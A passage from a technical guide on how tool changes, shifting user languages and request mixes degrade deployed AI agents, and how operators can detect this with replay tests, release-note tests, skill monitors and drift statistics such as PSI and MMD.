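Suppose the shop stored a reply with the fields `order_ref`, `item`, `ordered` and `delivered`, and the server has since renamed `delivered` to `delivery_date`. Of the five field names across the old and new replies, three match and two appear in only one reply, so the distance is 2/5, or 0.4. If the call returns the toaster instead of the kettle, every value differs and the distance is 1.

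ProbeID calculates a separate distance for the output, the status and any observed change in stored data, and combines them:

d = 1 − (1 − δ_output)(1 − δ_status)(1 − δ_state)

An unchanged status therefore can't dilute a difference in the output. The final score is the average of d over all the repeated calls.

Averaging over fields makes small changes in large replies hard to detect. If a reply lists 50 orders with four fields each, one wrong date gives a distance of only 0.005. Exact comparison counts any difference as 1, so it works better for tools with stable replies. Tools whose replies normally vary need a more tolerant measure. In tests with deliberately altered tools, exact comparison needed 64 random calls to reject every alteration that the stored calls could reveal, while the averaged distance needed 512.

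The method can't detect a change that none of the stored calls triggers. One altered tool accepted only seven distinct test inputs, and all seven produced the same replies as before. ProbeID also can't detect changes in the fields it removes before comparing replies, which include `date` and `id`. If the order server returned the delivery date in a field called `date`, ProbeID would miss a change to it.

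Generated inputs may also test very little of what users need. If the shop's software makes up an email address, the order server can only reply that the customer doesn't exist. The shop should create a test customer with two old orders and request the older one by number. If the server ignores the number, it returns the newer order and the check fails. These checks make real calls, so tools that change data, such as one that issues refunds, need a test environment.

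To see how real tools change, Chen and colleagues installed 16 public MCP servers at fixed versions and tested 59 read-only tools. They made each call three times at the start to measure normal variation, then replayed the calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same.

| Tools | Distance from the first replies | Explanation |
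|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | 0.23 to 1.00 | New weather data |
| One tool that recommends AWS documentation | 0.10 after a day, 1.00 from day 55 | Change in the online service behind it, cause unknown |
| Two file tools and one reference tool | 0.80 to 1.00 after a reinstall | New wording of validation errors |

The reinstall fetched the same server versions, but those servers depended on a validation library whose version they hadn't pinned. A company that pins only the server's version can therefore still get different behavior.

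None of the seven changes is known to have made a tool's answers wrong. A replay check would have raised seven alerts, and the three about weather tools would have been useless. For such tools, the operator could compare only field names and types. Changed error messages deserve more attention, because an agent may need them to correct its next call.

The census probably isn't a good guide to how often an operator should expect changes. The researchers chose well-known servers that needed no access key and ran them on their own machine, whereas the owner of a hosted server can change it at any time. Of the 35 tools with stable replies, ten answered every test call with an error, so for those ten the replay could only show whether the error had changed. The researchers also excluded three apparent changes that came from their test setup, such as a file tool listing an extra location after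 they renamed a directory.

### Tests written from release notes

If the owner announces a change, the operator can write a test for it. Suppose the order service's owner announces in a release note that a search by date no longer includes the last day of the range. An ordinary test that looks for an order from the middle of the range would still pass, so the operator needs a test that looks for an order from the last day.

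Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how much such a test helps when a language model repairs code after an upgrade. They did not test agents' tool calls, but repairing a wrapper around a changed service is a similar problem, since the repaired wrapper may run without errors and still return wrong data.

The study has 73 tasks based on 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In one, an upgrade makes a program print `3` where it used to print `Priority.HIGH`. Each task includes a requirement, an old program and a set of candidate repairs built from documented pieces of code. The researchers ran each candidate on visible inputs and released those that passed every check derived from the requirement. They then used hidden inputs to determine whether each repair was correct.

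On the 52 tasks used for the main result, checks on typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input written from the release note cut this to 6.5%, and the checks still blocked 1.0% of correct repairs. On changes that the researchers had added since an earlier study, the drop was similar, from 47.1% to 6.1%.

These shares depend on which wrong repairs the set contains. When the researchers added many more possible repairs, the share released on typical inputs fell to 0.278, because most of the new wrong ones failed obviously. They then added wrong repairs that matched the old program on typical inputs. The share of these that also passed the release-note test averaged 0.168 across tasks. Some of those that passed had a slightly wrong limit, or worked for one affected input but not for others. A single test of the last day in a date range could miss similar mistakes.

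A language model can write the extra inputs. The researchers gave GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, the requirement, the release note, and a typical input with its old output and checks, but not the program. The model didn't have to predict the expected results, because they came from running the old program on the old version. With up to three model-written inputs per task, the checks let through 7.0% of the wrong repairs.

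The researchers let the model decide which old results still applied, keeping only the inputs it marked as unaffected by the change. The share of wrong repairs released rose to 0.157 because the model had excluded many of the inputs that would have revealed the faults.

In a further experiment, models wrote entire programs instead of choosing from documented pieces. The release-note test was much less effective on GPT-5.6-luna's mistakes:

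| Model | Wrong programs that ran cleanly | Released on typical inputs | Released with the extra input |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 0.517 | 0.114 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65 | 0.653 | 0.113 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 0.713 | 0.481 |

GPT-5.6-luna made fewer mistakes, so these figures rest on only 23 programs from nine groups of related tasks. They suggest, but don't establish, that a better model's remaining errors may be harder to catch. Several tests around the documented change are safer than one. Among the 297 wrong repairs that matched the old program on typical inputs, 31 passed the researchers' extra input and 24 passed the model's inputs, but only 10 passed both.

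These tests depend on the owner announcing the change. The AWS recommendation tool in the ProbeID census changed completely without a new version number, so its operator might have had no release note to work from.

### Checking only what a saved procedure relies on

An agent's saved procedures, or skills, can mention many details that don't affect whether they work. Suppose the shop's procedure for finding orders uses the field `order_number` and links to a help page. Renaming the field can make the procedure fail, while moving the help page usually doesn't matter. A monitor that checks every detail will raise alerts for both changes.

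Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built a monitor called SkillGuard that tries to separate these cases. Pattern matching finds explicit mentions of things such as web addresses, package versions and settings. A language model then identifies assumptions that the patterns miss, and labels each item as operational or incidental. SkillGuard records the type of item, its role, its value and the passage it came from:

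c = (type, role, value, evidence)

It raises an alert only when a change affects an operational item. For the shop, `order_number` would be operational and the link incidental.

To test this, the researchers created DriftBench, which has 880 pairs of skills and possible changes. In 281 pairs, the change makes the skill outdated. Of these, 107 came from real package registries and changelogs, and a language model proposed the rest. The other 599 pairs contain no harmful change, although 250 of them alter a value such as a version number in a comment.

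SkillGuard raised no false alarms on those 599 pairs. Automated probes that checked values regardless of their role had a false-positive rate of 40%. A simpler method that extracted assumptions in one pass also raised no false alarms. SkillGuard's main advantage over that method was that it found 76% of the harmful changes instead of 45%. Its detection rate depended on the language model, and fell to 24% with the weakest of five.

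This part of the evaluation gave SkillGuard the old and new values of each change. Finding changes without that help was harder. In a scan of 49 real software-engineering skills, 22 were out of date according to labels fixed in advance. SkillGuard flagged 12 of these and missed 10. It also flagged two other skills, which the researchers later decided were out of date too.

SkillGuard was also worse at finding the changes that matter most for tool calls. With the strongest model, it found all changes to web addresses and versions in the analysed sample, but only 60% to 67% of changes to settings, schemas and deprecated functions. A tool that keeps its definition but behaves differently would usually go undetected, because SkillGuard doesn't run the skill.

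A precise alert makes repair easier. When the researchers told a language model which assumption had failed, it repaired 78% of skills in one attempt, compared with 10% when they told it only that the skill was out of date. When they gave it a plain description of the change, it repaired 60%, which was not statistically significantly different from 78%. The criterion was fairly narrow, since a repair passed if the new value had replaced the old one in the text.

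The shop could apply the same principle to its tool definitions. Its agent relies on `customer_email`, `order_number` and the delivery date, so the shop could block the tool immediately if any of these fields changes. A change to a field the agent never uses could wait for the next scheduled test. Changes to the tool's description shouldn't wait, as the train-ticket example showed.

### What tool owners can do

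The owner of the order server can prevent the silent failure by adding the new field before removing the old one:

1. All servers start accepting `order_ref` while continuing to accept `order_number` with the same meaning.
2. Once every server accepts both names, the owner publishes a schema that lists only `order_ref`. Agents with the old schema still get the right order, and agents with the new one don't have to choose between two similar fields.
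3. The owner counts the calls that still use `order_number`, and waits until stored tool lists have expired and these calls have stopped.
4. The servers then reject `order_number` with an error that gives the new name.

If the first two steps were reversed, calls containing `order_ref` could reach a server that doesn't accept it yet during a gradual update. During the transition, a server should reject a call that contains both the old and new field names with different values, because either value could identify the intended order.

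Renamed output fields need a similar transition. If replies contain both `delivered` and `delivery_date` for a while, the shop has time to update the code that shortens records. But the owner can't tell who still reads the old field, so it has to announce a removal date.

Rejecting unknown fields protects against mistakes that the owner didn't anticipate, such as a misspelt filter. The error should give the remedy as well as the problem, for example `Unknown field: order_number. Use order_ref instead.`

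Adding this rule to a lenient server can break agents that send harmless extra fields. The server's owner can first log such calls without rejecting them, then warn those agents' operators.

A field whose meaning changes needs a new name. If `order_number` began to refer to a shipment instead of an order, old calls would remain valid and no schema check would catch the error. Changing a field's default causes the same problem for calls that omit the field. An owner who has to change a default can make the field required during the transition, so that those calls fail visibly.

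The shop can't make another company follow these rules, but it can put an adapter between the agent and the order service. Rodrigues and Vas note that an adapter can absorb changes in the underlying interface, so the agent continues to see the same tool. Someone still has to update the adapter when the service changes. If the adapter keeps sending `order_number` to a lenient server, Maria gets the toaster again, so the shop should run its recorded test calls through the adapter to the real service.

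## When the users change: language, region and mix of requests

Input drift can lower an agent's accuracy in two ways. The agent may receive more of the requests that it already handled badly, or it may receive requests unlike anything in the reference set. In the second case, the old test scores can't be used to predict how well the agent will answer the new requests.

### When only the mix changes

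To take another case of covariate shift, suppose a support agent is right on 95% of English requests and 70% of Portuguese requests, and 5% of all requests are in Portuguese. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% = 93.75%

The company then launches in Portugal, and the Portuguese share rises to 30%:

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 70% = 87.5%

Neither group gets worse service than before, but wrong answers have doubled from 62.5 to 125 per 1,000 requests. Portuguese requests account for 90 of the 125, up from 15 of the 62.5.

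The average can fall even when the agent improves in both languages. If its accuracy had risen to 96% in English and 74% in Portuguese by the time of the launch, the new average would be 89.4%, below the old 93.75%. A team that watched only the average might undo a useful improvement.

To separate the two effects, let w and a be a group's share of requests and its accuracy before the change, and w′ and a′ the same figures afterwards. The change in overall accuracy is

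A′ − A = Σ (w′ − w) · a + Σ w′ · (a′ − a)

The first sum is the effect of the change in mix, and the second is the effect of better or worse answers within groups. In the example with the improved agent, the change in mix subtracts 6.25 points and the better answers add 1.9.

The split depends on how the operator defines the groups. Suppose 80% of the Portuguese requests came from Portugal, where the agent was right 75% of the time, and 20% came from Brazil, where it was right 50% of the time. That gives the 70% above. If Brazil's share later rises to 60%, accuracy in Portuguese falls to 60%. A breakdown by language would suggest that the agent had got worse at Portuguese, although its accuracy for each country had not changed.

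### Searching in one language for documents in another

After the kitchen shop launches in Spain, customers ask questions in Spanish, but most of the help centre is in English. A multilingual embedding model is supposed to place a question near the passage that answers it, even when the two are in different languages.

Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, tested this on two collections from government websites of the United Arab Emirates, one of 390 laws and one of travel information. Every document existed in both English and Arabic. The researchers kept one version of each, chosen at random, and generated about 3,600 questions in randomly chosen languages. They then measured how often at least one of the first 20 passages contained the answer:

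| Question | Document | Laws, BGE-M3 | Laws, M-E5 | Travel, BGE-M3 | Travel, M-E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 88% | 93% | 90% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 51% | 91% | 55% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 41% | 79% | 64% |
| English | English | 86% | 88% | 93% | 95% |

Both embedding models do well when the question and document are in the same language. M-E5 does much worse in both mixed-language cases, while BGE-M3 has serious trouble only with English questions about Arabic documents. These losses also made the answers less accurate. With BGE-M3, the system answered 68% of English questions correctly when the law was in English and 30% when it was in Arabic.

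To find the cause, the researchers repeated the search using only documents in the same language as the correct one. The differences between language pairs almost disappeared. So the models could match a question to a passage in another language, but they ranked passages poorly when English and Arabic were mixed together.

While the shop's help centre is entirely in English, a Spanish question can retrieve only English passages, so search may work nearly as well as before. Search could get worse once the shop translates 100 of its 700 articles into Spanish. A Spanish question about a cracked kettle might then retrieve Spanish passages on delivery and payment ahead of the English rule on damaged goods.

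Amiraz and colleagues raised the success rate by always retrieving ten passages in each language. The gain was about 3 to 5 points with BGE-M3 and about 20 with M-E5. They don't know how well this would work with more than two languages, or when one language has far more documents than the other.

Other studies have found the same preference using different methods. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) translated foreign-language passages into the language of the question and measured how far this moved them up the ranking. Retrievers strongly preferred passages in the question's language and in widely used languages. Although retrievers generally rank passages lower when their language differs from the question's, *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) used the same measure and found that they still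 rank English passages highly.

Many systems pass the search results to a reranker, a second model that rescores them. In *All Languages Matter* (2026), about 60% of the documents that one popular reranker favoured were in English or the question's language. That share alone is weak evidence of language bias, because English documents may contain more of the answers.

*Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) used a better control for the last stage, in which the language model reads the passages. It changed only the language of one relevant document in the prompt. Models were more likely to cite the document correctly if it was in English or the question's language, and they often cited irrelevant English documents. Retrieving the right passage in another language therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

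### Dates, amounts and words in tool fields

When the users' language changes, the model can also put wrong values into tool calls. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, give the example of a customer who asks in Spanish to add gluten-free bread to an order. The model picks the right function but fills in the item as "gluten-free bread" instead of "pan sin gluten". If the catalogue is in Spanish, the lookup may find nothing.

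One study translated tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard into Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch. On one set of Spanish requests, Qwen2.5-14B chose the right function and filled in all required fields 91% of the time. But the text in those fields was in the right language only 52% of the time, and the whole call was correct 32% of the time. Fine-tuning on Spanish examples raised the share with text in the right language to 79% and the share of fully correct calls to 67%.

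The untrained model's scores exaggerate the problem. The test used only 832 requests, about 16% of the dataset, and the researchers chose some of those because a model had already made this mistake on them.

The opposite mistake occurs when a tool expects English and the model copies the user's words. *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam et al., 2026) tested tool calls for requests in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) reports from those results that GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and Qwen-Next-80B's from 5.5% to 46.5%. Models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but wrote the field values in the user's language. A general instruction to use the customer's language, or always to use English, would therefore fix calls to some tools and break calls to others, so each field's description needs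 to name the language it expects.

An agent can misread numbers and dates even when a request contains no foreign words. A Spanish customer who writes that the shop charged her "1.299 €" means one thousand two hundred and ninety-nine euros. If the model copies 1.299 into the numeric `amount` field of a refund tool, she gets €1.30. The date 03/04/2026 is 3 April in Spain and Britain but 4 March in the United States, so it remains ambiguous even if the agent knows that the customer writes in English. An amount without a currency, or a capacity without a unit, is also ambiguous.

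A schema check accepts all these values because they have the right type. The tool's owner can reduce these mistakes by requiring dates as year, month and day, and adding separate fields for currency and unit. The server can also compare a refund with the price in the order record. Chauhan and colleagues measured the language of values but not decimal marks or units, so their results don't show how often agents make these mistakes.

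Formatting rules seem to cause much of the trouble with tool calls in other languages. *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* (2025) found that models chose the right function far more often than they got both the function and all its values right, and attributed the gap mainly to formatting rather than comprehension.

### What happens to whole conversations

Errors in search and tool fields matter to the user only if they change the outcome. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) measured outcomes in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. It adapted a customer-service benchmark from the same family as the simulated bank described earlier, with tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Qwen3-235B simulated the customer, and the agent was GPT-5-mini, Kimi-K2.5 or Qwen3-235B itself. Each agent attempted every task three times.

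The researchers changed one part of the environment at a time, and finally all of it:

| Part in the local language | Average success | Reliability over three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Conversation only | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Tool schemas only | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Conversation, tools, policies and database | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Reliability here is the chance that all three attempts succeed, divided by the chance that a single attempt does. The score for tool schemas covers only two of the three agents, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

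The average success rate barely changed when customers wrote in another language but the tools and policies stayed in English. It fell more when the policies and records were also translated. In that setting, Thai had the lowest success rate, 0.45, and Mandarin the highest, 0.58. Retail was Qwen3-235B's best domain in English, at 0.59, but its worst when everything was translated, at 0.25.

When everything was translated, agents missed a required action about six times per 100 turns and broke a guideline about as often, but they put a wrong value into a tool call less than once per 100 turns. The benchmark's software converted local-language values to English before running each call, so Chauhan and colleagues' count probably misses some errors.

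Some of the decline may also come from the simulated customers, which made a serious mistake in 21% of the English conversations and in 23% to 31% of the fully translated ones. Real customers would not become less competent when they wrote in their own language.

### The right document for the wrong country

A customer's language is not a reliable guide to her location. Suppose the shop gives customers in Spain 60 days to return damaged goods and customers in Mexico 30 days, and has an article in Spanish for each country. The articles differ only in the country name and the number of days, so their vectors are almost the same. A customer in Mexico who doesn't mention where she lives may get the article for Spain, which is genuine, up to date and relevant to her question but has the wrong deadline for her.

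The retriever's language preference can cause a similar mistake within one country. A British customer who lives in Madrid writes in English, and the search returns the British policy.

The agent can avoid both mistakes by taking the country from the order record and using it as a search filter. If there is no order yet, it has to ask the user for the country. The operator should also decide what happens when a country has no article, because a search without a filter will return some other country's rule.

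Average accuracy can hide these errors for a long time. If every request in the reference set came from Britain, an agent that always applied the British policy would score perfectly on choosing the right policy.

### Misspellings, padding and unfamiliar words

New users may also phrase the same question differently. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) took questions from three public datasets and made five versions of each question for every type of change. They used GPT-4o to make the tone more formal, add unnecessary information or make the question ambiguous. They used other software to add typing errors to 10% or 25% of the words, replacing letters with their neighbours on an English keyboard.

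The table gives Recall@5 for two of the four retrievers. BGE is an embedding model, and BM25 is a keyword search method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question. Natural Questions contains general questions from Google users, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions.

| Change to the question | BGE, general | BM25, general | BGE, biomedical | BM25, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
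| None | 64.6% | 35.9% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| More formal | 61.7% | 32.8% | 34.8% | 37.9% |
| Padded | 55.1% | 23.6% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| Ambiguous | 51.6% | 23.6% | 30.2% | 33.4% |
| Typing errors in 10% of words | 50.0% | 25.9% | 30.4% | 35.9% |
| Typing errors in 25% of words | 34.4% | 17.1% | 27.8% | 29.9% |

A formal tone did little harm, while frequent typing errors cut BGE's recall on general questions by nearly half. Padding hurt keyword search more than embedding search, presumably because every extra word can match an irrelevant document. On the biomedical questions, BM25 lost more recall than BGE at both error levels, so the figures don't consistently support Perçin and colleagues' conclusion that keyword search handles typing errors better.

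The language models that wrote the answers were less sensitive to spelling errors. When given the correct documents directly, they mostly coped with errors in 10% of the words, but ambiguous questions still lowered their accuracy.

An agent should be less affected than this simple pipeline, which searches with the user's exact words. The shop's agent writes its own search query, so it can correct "ketle" and drop the story about who gave Maria the kettle. It can't recover information that an ambiguous message leaves out, so it needs to ask for it.

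Typing errors also vary between countries because keyboard layouts differ. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues built a generator that imitates the mistakes people make on each language's keyboard layout. A company that wants misspelt test requests for a new market could use such a tool instead of basing the errors on an English layout.

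Correctly spelt words can cause trouble too. An Argentine customer in Madrid may call her kettle a "pava", which in Spain means a turkey hen. A multilingual model may represent both meanings, but the shop's staff are unlikely to have thought of including the word in the reference set.

### Requests the tests never covered

Some new requests have no answer in the index. For example, customers in the Canary Islands may ask about customs charges when the shop has no article about them. The search still returns the ten nearest passages, probably about delivery costs, and the agent may tell the customer that delivery is free without mentioning the customs charge. More accurate search can't fix this. Somebody has to notice the missing topic and write the article, and until then the agent should pass such questions to a person.

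The sender can change as well as the topic. Suppose Maria's software assistant contacts the shop for her. It might send one message about six orders, require the reply in a fixed data format and resend the message every minute until it gets a reply. The shop's agent may never have handled such a message in testing. If the reply contains the wrong deadline, Maria's assistant may act on it before she sees it. A few such assistants could also change the mix of requests considerably, because software can send far more messages than a person.

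An operator can limit this effect by recording, where possible, whether each request came from a person or a program, and reporting accuracy separately for each. Counting customers as well as requests would show whether a sudden rise in one topic comes from many customers or from one customer's faulty script.

### How much requests change in practice

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied real changes in what people ask. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI models in exchange for sharing their data. The researchers took 479,000 opening messages classified as English, sent between April 2023 and May 2024, and divided them in three ways:

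- by time, into 12 equal periods
- by user group, according to how early people started and how often they wrote
- by place, using nine cities and regions such as California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo

This gave 192 settings in which a model trained on one population answered requests from another. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on 27 training sets each, producing 81 models. They compared each model with one fine-tuned from the same base on requests from the target population. Both answered 100 new requests from that population, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

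Several scores measured how different the requests were. One of them, MAUVE, compares two collections of texts and is close to 1 when the collections are alike.

| Difference between training and test | Settings | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

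Random samples of the English messages scored 0.96 against each other, so all three differences are far larger than chance would produce. Both the difference and the loss rate tended to grow as the training data got older.

The paper's summary describes the result as large performance drops with a "73% average loss". This figure is the average share of comparisons that a model lost to its rival trained on the new population, not a fall in accuracy. If both models answered every question correctly but the judge always preferred the rival's more detailed replies, the loss rate would be 100% and accuracy would be unchanged.

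The average also combines very different results. Excluding ties, the models with older training data lost 54% of their comparisons over time, which is close to even. The loss rates for user groups and places were close to 100%, which is surprising for two models with the same base and equally large training sets. Near-copies of the test requests in the training data might explain part of the difference. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but they found that heavy users often sent variations of one template, so a model trained on the same group could have seen almost the same request before.

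A few heavy users could also make places look more different than they are. The sample messages from Pennsylvania include two requests for scripts about college sports teams, and those from Massachusetts include a story set in a particular television series. One of the supposedly English messages from Paris is in French.

MAUVE scores didn't predict which type of change would do more damage. User groups were more alike than time periods (0.61 versus 0.54), but the loss rate across user groups was twice as high. The design of the time tests may partly explain this. In those tests, the competing model's training data covered the same early months plus some later ones, while in the user-group tests the two models were trained on separate populations.

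LENS is good evidence that requests change a lot, but much weaker evidence of how far an agent's accuracy will fall. All the models were small and fine-tuned on at most 10,000 messages, whereas many agents use a much larger general model. The messages date from 2023 and 2024, and the study used only the first message of each conversation. It involved no document search or tools, and a language model gave the verdicts.

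The researchers also read 90 pairs of messages to see what had changed. Later messages tended to be longer and gave more instructions about format. One from a heavy user still contained the placeholder `{message}`, as if a person or a program had sent a template without filling it in.

### Testing for the new mix before launch

An operator who expects new users can estimate the effect of the mix in advance, using results for each group and the shares it expects:

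A_expected = Σ w′ · a

For the agent with English and Portuguese users, overall accuracy is 95 − 25s percent, where s is the Portuguese share as a fraction. A 30% share gives the 87.5% from the beginning of this section. The company can also work backwards from a target. If it wants at least 90% accuracy overall, the agent can take up to 20% Portuguese requests without any improvement. Launch forecasts are often wrong, so it makes sense to calculate accuracy for several mixes.

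Re-weighting the individual test requests gives the same estimate. If the Portuguese share goes from 5% to 30%, each Portuguese request counts six times as much as before, and each English one counts about 0.74 times as much (0.70/0.95).

Heavy weights make the estimate less certain. If the reference set has 1,900 English requests and 100 Portuguese ones, the 70% for Portuguese has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the re-weighted average has a margin of about 2.8 points. Labelling 1,400 English and 600 Portuguese requests instead would halve the margin for the average with the same amount of labelling. A company that knows it will launch in Portugal should therefore test a far larger share of Portuguese requests than it currently receives.

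Re-weighting assumes that new Portuguese-speaking customers ask the same kinds of questions as the old ones. It can't correct for questions about customs or Brazilian policies if the reference set has no examples of them to weight more heavily. Grouping requests by language, country and topic makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer requests in each group.

For a language with no test requests, the operator can translate existing ones. Machine translation may be good enough, since native speakers who checked 1,004 pieces of text for SEATauBench found only four errors that could change the correct action or result. But translated requests still describe the old customers' problems, so the shop should also ask people in Spain to write new ones.

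English results are only a partial guide to choosing a model for other languages. Across nine combinations of agent and domain, Nguyen and colleagues found that success in English correlated with success in each of the other languages at 0.90 to 0.96. For reliability over three attempts, the correlation was 0.88 with Mandarin but only 0.49 with Thai. An agent that is consistent in English may therefore be inconsistent in Thai, and the operator needs to run each Thai test several times to check.

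Public benchmarks can narrow the choice further. *MASSIVE-Agents*, by Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, provides function-calling tests in 52 languages, with about 900 requests per language. The tests use their own set of 55 functions, so a good score doesn't show that a model can fill in the fields of the shop's refund tool.

The shop can get more realistic requests by opening the agent to a small share of Spanish customers first. Staff check every answer for the first few hundred requests, add those requests to the reference set with the correct answers, and recalculate the expected accuracy before opening the agent to everyone else.

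## Measuring whether live requests still resemble the tested ones

Once the shop has opened to Spanish customers, it can check whether live requests resemble the ones it tested by comparing the 500 requests in the reference set with a window of live ones, such as the latest 1,500. If nothing has changed, both samples come from the same distribution and differ only by chance. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) write this in *ASK-NN* as the hypothesis f ≡ g, where f is the distribution of the reference sample and g is that of the new sample.

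Comparing live requests with the tested ones doesn't require correct answers, which live requests lack. Banks monitor their lending models this way for the same reason. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses models that predict whether a borrower will default within 12 months. A bank has to wait a year to check those predictions, so in the meantime it compares today's applicants with the customers it used to build the model. Comparing requests in this way covers only P(x), the frequency of each request.

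### Comparing categories

Suppose every request has a label for its language. Let qⱼ be the share of language j in the reference set and pⱼ its share in the live window. The population stability index (PSI), the usual measure in banking, is

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

If the mix of requests moves from 95% English and 5% Portuguese to 70% English and 30% Portuguese, English contributes (0.70 − 0.95) × ln(0.70/0.95) = 0.076 and Portuguese contributes (0.30 − 0.05) × ln(0.30/0.05) = 0.448, for a PSI of about 0.52. A common rule of thumb, which du Pisanie and colleagues quote, treats a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change and 0.25 or more as a substantial one. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) quotes a stricter rule that treats anything above 0.10 as significant drift. A PSI of 0.15 would be a small change under the first rule but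 a reason to recalibrate the model under the second.

The Jensen-Shannon distance compares each distribution with the average of the two, aⱼ = (pⱼ + qⱼ)/2:

JSD = √( [½ KL(p‖a) + ½ KL(q‖a)] / ln 2 ), where KL(p‖a) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / aⱼ)

For the same language mix, the average is 82.5% and 17.5%. The two KL terms are 0.047 and 0.071, and the distance is about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. A third measure, the overlap, is the sum of the smaller share in each category. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend it because people without statistical training can understand it.

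| Change in shares | PSI | Jensen-Shannon distance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 to 70/30 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 75% |
| 95/5 to 90/10 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 95% |
| 95/5/0 to 93/5/2 | Infinite | 0.10 | 98% |
| 50/50 to 50.5/49.5 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 99.5% |

In the third row, 2% of live requests are in French and the reference set has none, so the formula for PSI divides by zero. Operators often replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. French adds 0.06 to PSI if they use 0.1%, and 0.11 if they use 0.01%. The Jensen-Shannon distance can be calculated without replacing the zero.

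PSI is also very sensitive to rare categories. A rise of one percentage point adds 0.024 to PSI if the category starts at 0.1% of requests, but only 0.00025 if it starts at 40%. Sudjianto and Burakov consider this sensitivity useful for monitoring, where missing a real change is worse than a false alarm. However, it also means that a handful of requests can dominate the result.

Chance alone can produce a high PSI in a small sample. With k categories, n reference requests and m live ones, the average PSI without any drift is about

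(k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten equally common topics, 500 reference requests and 100 live ones, this is 0.11, which is above the lower threshold. With 5,000 live requests, it is 0.02. The meaning of a fixed threshold therefore depends on how many requests are in the window.

du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simulation that sets the threshold for a given window size. The computer draws many artificial windows from the reference shares, calculates the PSI of each and takes the value that only 5% of them exceed. Sudjianto and Burakov instead derive a standard error for PSI and treat the ratio of the two as normally distributed when nothing has changed. That can't be right, because PSI is never negative, so the simulation is safer.

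All these measures depend on the labels, so they miss changes within a category, such as Brazilian customers replacing Portuguese ones under the label "Portuguese". They can also miss a change in how categories combine. Suppose half the requests are in Spanish and half are about returns. If Spanish speakers switch from asking about delivery to asking about returns, and English speakers do the reverse, the language and topic shares stay the same. Comparing combinations of labels would reveal the change, but 11 languages and 25 intents make 275 combinations, most of them with very few requests.

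### Comparing embeddings

An operator can avoid choosing labels by comparing the requests' embeddings. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k that gives a high value to two similar vectors and a low value to two different ones. For reference vectors x₁ to xₙ and live vectors y₁ to yₘ, the usual estimate is

MMD² = 1/(n(n−1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m−1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(nm) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

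where the first two sums leave out pairs of a vector with itself. In words, it is the average similarity among reference requests, plus the average similarity among live requests, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If the three averages are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, MMD² is 0.20. If both samples come from one distribution, the averages should be almost equal and the result close to zero.

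MMD also works for categories. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for auditing companies that sell access to language models, uses a kernel that equals 1 when two tool choices match and 0 when they don't. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between each category's share in the two distributions, which for the language mix would be 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) equivalently defines MMD as the largest difference between a function's average values under the two distributions, taken over a restricted family of functions.

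To test whether an MMD value could be due to chance, the operator can pool the requests, relabel them at random as old or new, and recalculate MMD many times. The p-value is the share of relabellings that give a value at least as large as the original one. This assumes that requests are independent. If one faulty script sent 40 of them, relabelling them separately makes the result look more certain than it is, so the operator should relabel each sender's requests as a block.

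Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, measured how large a new group must be before MMD detects it. They were looking for people who send a model many queries to copy it, but the calculation would be the same for any new group of users. A fixed embedding model converted the 1,500 queries in each window to vectors. They compared batches of normal queries with one another 1,000 times and set the threshold at the value that 5% of these comparisons exceeded.

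| New group's share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

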